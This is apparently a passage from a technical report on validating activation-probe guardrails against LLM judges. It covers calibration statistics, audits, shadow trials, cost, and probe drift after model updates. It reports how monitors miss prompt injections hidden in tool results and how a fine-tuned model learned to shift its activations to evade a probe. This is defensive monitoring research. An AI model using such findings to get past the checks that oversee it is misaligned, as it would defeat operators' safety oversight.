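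The company should therefore repeat the comparison for each important type of harm, each language its users write in and each foreseeable change in traffic. Kramár and colleagues, for example, set thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts. In their long attacks, they also put the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code, since a guardrail might detect it better in one position than another.

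The guarantee described earlier holds only if the test traffic resembles the calibration data. If the company tests on different data and the FPR rises, it can't tell whether the calibration set was too small or the traffic was too different. A second test set drawn from the same source as the calibration data would distinguish the two causes. If the probe's FPR stays within its limit on that set but exceeds it on coding prompts, the coding prompts are the problem, and the company can add some to the calibration data.

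Each group also needs enough cases. Even if a guardrail had flagged none of the 61 harmless security conversations in Kramár and colleagues' test, its true FPR could have been as high as 4.8%. If a company has 50 harmful exchanges for a type of harm and the guardrails disagree on 10% of them, the interval for the difference in TPR extends almost 9 points to either side. A sample of that size might reveal a complete failure, but it can't confirm that the difference is within a margin of 3 points.

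Requiring the probe to pass in every group also makes a good probe more likely to fail by chance. A probe with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. The company can reserve strict margins and large samples for the most dangerous types of harm, and check the other groups only for large losses. It shouldn't test every group and then count only those in which the probe did well.

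Finally, the result depends on the training run, because a probe starts from random weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest error on the validation data. Across designs, the weighted error on the test data was lower for this run than for the middle-ranked run, by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3. The choice of design mattered more, since among the middle-ranked runs the best design had an error of 2.5% and the mean linear probe had an error of 6.4%.

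They then estimated how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole process. They repeatedly drew 100 runs at random from those they had already trained, picked the run with the lowest validation error, and compared its test error with the other design's. The selected probe, which averages over ten-token windows, beat the linear probes every time but beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. This method accounts for the randomness of training but not for the choice of test prompts, so a design that won every time could still do worse on a new set of prompts.

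A company should run the non-inferiority test on the exact probe it plans to deploy. The spread between training runs shows how much the result might change when the company retrains the probe. A prompted judge can also give different verdicts on the same exchange, so the company should run it several times on each exchange to find out how many of the disagreements between probe and judge come from the judge's inconsistency.

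### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao applied many of these rules to probes on four tasks. The first was to recognise high-stakes inputs, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. The second was to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. The third was to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results, using the AgentDojo benchmark. The fourth was to predict whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task.

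In each setting, Gao compared the probe with a text-only monitor and with a combination of the two. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs was a simple word-based classifier. In the other settings, the text monitor also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Gao set thresholds for FPR limits of 5% and 10%, with the 95% guarantee described earlier. The table shows the FPR and TPR on the test data.

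| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: FPR / TPR | 10% limit: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| Refusals | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
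| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Hidden instructions | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Hidden instructions | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 0.0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Hidden instructions | Both | 0.799 | 0.0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Hidden instructions | Probe, mean of tokens | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 10.5% |
| Browser failures | Probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

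Before looking at these results, Gao required a TPR of at least 80% at both limits, which no monitor achieved. Gao describes the 80% as a choice for this project, so another company might accept less.

Part of the shortfall comes from having too few calibration cases. For high-stakes inputs, Gao had only 69 harmless cases, so guaranteeing an FPR of at most 5% required setting the threshold at the highest score among them. The probe's actual FPR was 1.0%, and it caught only half of the high-stakes inputs. The refusal setting had 372 calibration cases, so Gao could use the twelfth-highest score.

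The browser setting had 23 calibration cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% false-positive rate, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. An automated report could easily show this as a false-positive rate of zero, which would look like a success.

The hidden-instructions setting produced the largest gap between AUROC and usefulness. The probe that averaged activations across all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions. This can happen when some harmless cases score higher than every harmful one. For example, if 5% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the other 95% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold with an FPR below 5% catches no harmful cases.

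This probe was part of a secondary analysis. Gao had chosen in advance a probe on the last token as the main one, and it caught 2 of the 38 cases. With so few cases, the true TPR could be between 0.6% and 17.8%, but even the top of that range is poor. At the 10% limit, the main probe caught 20 cases but also raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt, an FPR of 18.7%. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The agent and thresholds were the same for both sets, but the user tasks were different.

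Scoring by case rather than by attempt also had a large effect on the results. The agent attempted each case ten times, sometimes obeying the hidden instructions and sometimes not. Gao counted a case as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its harmless attempts, and as a catch if it flagged any of its harmful ones. A case could count as both, and 31 did. This way of counting suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times, but not one that runs each task once or stops at the first alarm.

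When Gao recalculated the results using only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor's TPR at the 5% limit rose from 5.3% to 35.7%, although that test had only 14 harmful cases. Its TPR at the 10% limit ranged from 4.8% to 94.4% across the ten attempts taken separately. A company therefore can't apply a TPR measured under one retry policy to another.

The average across cases also hid differences between environments. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in a simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat program. The text monitor's FPR there was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. Gao's guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so one group of users could receive most of the false alarms even when the guarantee holds.

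In the refusal setting, Gao also tried training probes for low false positive rates. One version lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the TPR at the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, while the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A team choosing between the original probe and this version by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that limit. But a version trained for the 5% limit reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying both versions, so the experiments don't establish that this kind of training works.

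At the 5% limit, adding the probe to the text monitor raised the TPR by 26 points for high-stakes inputs and 11 points for refusals, and the confidence intervals for both gains excluded zero. Adding the probe didn't help on the hidden instructions, but Gao does not conclude that probes fail in general. The hidden-instruction test had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, and it used one attack method and activations from a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. The four settings are not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how often probes fail. None of the text monitors was a guard model or a judge already in use as a guardrail, so a company would have to repeat the comparison with the judge it wants to replace.

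## Testing a replacement on live traffic and after model updates

A company whose probe passes the offline test should run it in shadow deployment before letting it block anything. The stored exchanges used in that test go out of date as users bring up new subjects and attackers change their wording. The serving software may also give the probe slightly different activations from those in the test.

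### Running both checks on the same traffic

In a shadow trial, the judge and the probe check every exchange, but only the judge can block one. The software records each check's score and verdict, and the token at which it first flagged the exchange. People then label the exchanges that only one check flagged, without seeing which one, and a random sample of those that neither flagged. They should also label the exchanges that both flagged, because each check's false positive rate (FPR) depends on them.

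The judge's actions can make it impossible to tell what the probe would have done. If the judge blocks a prompt before the protected model reads it, the probe has no activations to score, and if the judge stops an answer halfway, the probe cannot score the rest. To keep the comparison fair, the server can process blocked prompts and finish stopped answers in the background, then discard the text. This adds little computation because the judge flags few exchanges.

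Suppose a trial covers a million exchanges and produces these invented results.

| | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 300 | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Only the judge flags | 400 | 400 | 12 | 388 |
| Only the probe flags | 500 | 500 | 8 | 492 |
| Neither flags | 998,800 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The judge raised 628 false alarms and the probe 732. The difference of 104 has a 95% confidence interval from 46 to 162, or about 0.005 to 0.016 percentage points. This estimate is nearly twenty times as precise as the one from the earlier comparison on 10,000 harmless exchanges, and it required people to label only the 1,200 flagged exchanges.

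A threshold set on other data may also flag a different share of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their early exchange judge to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it flagged 0.038% of production traffic. When they set a probe and their judges to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the judges did. The company should therefore report results separately for each main group of users, as in the offline test.

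### Harm that both checks miss

In the example, people found 80 harmful exchanges, of which the judge caught 72 (90%) and the probe 68 (85%). Their true positive rates (TPRs) could be much lower, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges both checks missed. Finding no harm in 5,000 random exchanges shows, with 95% confidence, only that the harmful share is below about 0.06%, which still allows about 600 missed cases among 998,800 exchanges. If there were 600, the judge's TPR would be 10.6% and the probe's 10%.

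Reducing the limit to 60 missed cases would take 50,000 labels, again provided that the labellers found no harm. One person labelling 200 exchanges a day would need 250 days.

There is a tempting shortcut, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the two checks made mistakes independently, the number of harmful exchanges both missed would be about:

missed by both ≈ only the judge × only the probe ÷ both = 12 × 8 ÷ 60 = 1.6

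But the probe's and the judge's mistakes probably overlap, especially if the probe learned from the judge's labels. An attack in an unfamiliar cipher might get past both every time without affecting this estimate.

Harm that both checks miss doesn't affect the difference between the number of cases each catches. That difference depends only on the 20 harmful exchanges on which they disagree, which are too few for a useful estimate. The probe caught 5 percentage points fewer of the 80 known cases than the judge, plus or minus 11 points. By the earlier sample-size formula, showing that the loss is under 3 points would take about 2,200 harmful exchanges, or 27 million exchanges of traffic, even if the true loss were zero.

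A longer trial wouldn't show how attackers will respond to the probe. During the trial, only the judge's refusals affect them, so they have no reason to look for wordings that evade the probe.

The company therefore has to add harmful cases. It can send the attacks from its offline test through the live system, using marked test accounts so that they don't distort the traffic statistics. Comparing each probe score with the offline score for the same text also reveals faults in the installation, such as a hook on the wrong layer. The company needs to pay people to design attacks against the probe itself. Cunningham and colleagues combined shadow deployment with paid attackers.

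### Measuring delay and cost under load

Delay is better measured by replaying a recorded busy period of traffic on test servers than in a shadow trial, where both checks are running and may compete for the same hardware. The test should replay the traffic three times, once with no guardrail, once with the judge and once with the probe. It should send each request at its recorded time, even if earlier ones haven't finished. If the test waits for each answer before sending the next request, queues can't build up and the system looks faster than it is.

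For each set-up, the company should measure the time to the first token and to the complete answer, and report the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile of both. With 10,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 99th percentile runs from about the 98.8th to the 99.2th percentile of the measured delays.

The comparison is fair only if the judge uses prompt caching and suitable batching and returns a short verdict, and the probe runs in the production serving software with all the usual optimisations turned on.

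Memory affects cost because it limits how many requests a server can handle at once. If the protected model has 32 layers and its KV cache stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, each token takes up 131 kilobytes. A judge with 16 gigabytes of weights on the same chip would take up the space of about 122,000 cached tokens, or 61 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. A probe with 8 megabytes of weights would take up the space of 61 tokens, plus whatever its copied activations need.

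Throughput is the number of requests a server completes per second while its slowest responses stay within an agreed time limit. Dividing a chip's rent by its throughput gives the cost per request, including software overhead. For example, if a chip that costs $2.39 an hour handles 20 requests a second without the probe and 19.8 with it, the probe raises the cost per million requests from $33.19 to $33.53, a marginal cost of 34 cents.

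### Probes on an updated model

If the company fine-tunes the protected model after the probe passes, the same text will produce different activations, but the probe's weights will be unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often this makes a probe unreliable.

Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the probes without retraining them. The tasks were to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among similar-sounding safe ones. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small additions to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Each of the 2,520 results covers one combination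 of model, task, update, layer and training run.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Losses also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal information showed a loss of at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the tests on telling unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. These percentages include layers that a developer might never have chosen, so they aren't failure rates for deployed probes.

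AUROC again understated how much performance fell at low FPRs. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. The TPR figure is imprecise because most tasks had at most about 150 harmless test cases, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to only one or two of them.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, partly repeated this work on two Qwen2.5 models. Fine-tuning the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals lowered the probes' AUROC by 5 to 10 points out of 100, while quantisation lowered it by 0.2 to 3.6 points. They used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording. Duan's most stable probes used the same prompts but hardly changed after fine-tuning. A company therefore can't infer from a similar probe's stability after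 someone else's update that its own probe will stay accurate after an update.

There is also evidence that probes can keep working after much larger changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from 800,000 examples written with DeepSeek-R1. On prompts from outside the training source, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

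The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but a probe can still rank prompts correctly if the old direction still separates the two groups well enough. Differences in method may help explain why Tsatsos's probes held up better than many of Duan's. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of plain prompts and selected layers using training data, while Duan used only the final token of chat-formatted prompts and tested six fixed layers.

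Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, at their default threshold, the probes flagged more such prompts on the reasoning models, even though they seemed reusable based on their AUROC.

An update can do this by shifting every score by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The table uses the earlier example, in which scores are normally distributed and harmful exchanges score four standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. The threshold stays where it was before the update.

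| Shift in all scores | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Up by half a standard deviation | 0.5% | 92% |
| None | 0.1% | 82% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.02% | 66% |

The upward shift raises false alarms nearly fivefold, so users would complain about it. The downward shift is more dangerous because the probe misses almost twice as many harmful exchanges, while users notice only fewer refusals.

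### Recalibrating, realigning or retraining

The smallest repair is to reset the threshold. The company runs a new sample of harmless exchanges, at least as large as the one it needed the first time, through the updated model and sets the threshold from their scores. *Operating-Point Failure* cites work by Berlin that refits a security detector's false-alarm curve at every release. Resetting the threshold restores the FPR, but the company still has to run its harmful cases through the updated model to find out whether the TPR has fallen.

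The guarantee also has to be renewed, because Gao's 95% confidence applies to one threshold on one distribution of traffic, not to a series of releases. If each of twelve releases had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the FPR limit, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did.

If the probe no longer separates the cases well, the company can try to translate the new activations into the old ones. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a map A so that, for each prompt:

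A × new activations ≈ old activations

The old probe then scores the translated activations. If A is a matrix and the probe is linear, the translation adds no work at run time, because w · (Ax) equals (Aᵀw) · x. The developer can calculate the new weights, Aᵀw, once and use them directly.

This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a set of 216 tests. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. But for personal information and harmful requests, the repaired probes roughly matched their original AUROC. In a separate check of 42 cases, retraining on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The information had therefore usually survived the update, but the old weights no longer extracted it correctly. Neither result shows that the repaired probes work at an FPR of 0.1%.

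Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less sensitive to model updates. Their "anchored" probe uses the angles between an exchange's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, instead of the activations themselves. After fine-tuning, the version that combines several layers lost 0.1 to 4.2 points of AUROC, at most about half the standard probe's loss. With 32 layers of 4,096 activations each and 600 example prompts, the comparisons take about 157 million operations per token. A one-layer linear probe needs about 19,000 times fewer operations, while an eight-billion-parameter judge needs about 100 times more.

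Anchored probes can also work on models unrelated to the one they were trained on, where an ordinary probe usually does no better than guessing. On answers to BeaverTails prompts, the mean AUROC fell from 94.9 on the original model to 86.4 on another model in the study's main group. On three models from other families, it ranged from 57.5 to 79.2, but those figures are uncertain because the models gave so few unsafe answers. A company could use such a probe as a starting point for a new model, but not as the only guardrail.

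Some updates may teach a model to evade the probe. *Operating-Point Failure* cites a study in which a model fine-tuned with a very small LoRA adapter learned to change its activations along the direction a monitor read. Refitting the monitor on the model's ordinary activations didn't fix this. Tests of a new version therefore have to include attempts to evade the probe, especially if the model's training used the probe's score in any way.

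### Judges on an updated model

These problems don't affect a separate judge or a probe on a second, fixed model like the one Guan and colleagues used, because both need only the text of an exchange.

However, a new model may write longer answers, use more languages or disguise its output more skilfully. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49.0% under the other. A successor that lost less accuracy would give attackers better answers in a form the judge might rarely have seen.

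An update can also make a model produce more harmful answers for a guardrail to catch. Guan and colleagues trained three models to resist harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless instructions. The average success rate of one jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. Even if a guardrail's TPR stayed the same, many more harmful answers could get past it. The company should therefore retest the judge as well as the probe.

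### Replacing the judge in stages

After the shadow trial, the company can let the probe act for 1% of users while the judge runs on the same traffic without acting. It should assign whole accounts, rather than single exchanges, to the probe or the judge. Otherwise an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the weaker check. If the results hold, the company can raise the share in steps, with enough time at each step to label the cases where the probe and judge disagree.

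Even when the probe covers everyone, the judge should keep checking a random sample. At the $129 per million prompts measured for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, checking 1% of traffic costs $1.29 per million exchanges, provided the hardware does other work the rest of the time. At a million exchanges a day, the rates in the shadow trial imply that the sample would contain about four harmful exchanges a month that only the judge caught. If an update made the probe miss half of what it used to catch, that number would rise to about 13, and the company might need weeks to notice the change.

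Stored attacks give a much faster warning. The company can run the probe on the same 500 stored attacks every day. If it normally catches 440, a sudden fall to 400 almost certainly means that something else in the system has changed, because the texts and the probe stay the same.

The company should write down in advance which results bring the judge back. These limits illustrate the idea for the probe in the example.

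| Measurement | Result that brings the judge back |
|---|---|
| Stored attacks caught, out of 500 | Below 425 |
| Alarms per million exchanges, normally 800 | Below 600 or above 1,000 |
| FPR from labelled alarms | Above 0.1% |
| Harmful exchanges in the judge's sample that the probe missed | More than 10 in a month |
| Protected model's weights | Any fine-tuning or replacement, until the probe passes its tests again |

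The last rule follows Duan's recommendation to recheck probes after any fine-tuning. Duan also suggests a quick check after quantisation, because a few probes failed after it. The limits shouldn't be so tight that chance alone triggers them. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of bringing the judge back unnecessarily at least once in 30 days. Bringing the judge back should still take less evidence than removing it did, because an unnecessary return adds some expense and delay, while waiting could let harmful answers through.

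The company also needs enough hardware to switch the judge back on for all traffic. At 0.19 seconds per prompt, judging a million exchanges a day would take at least three chips, and more at busy times, while judging a 1% sample takes a small part of one. If the company keeps all the chips idle in case of trouble, it saves almost nothing by switching the judge off. It can instead use them for work it can interrupt, such as checking old logs, and rehearse switching back before it has to.
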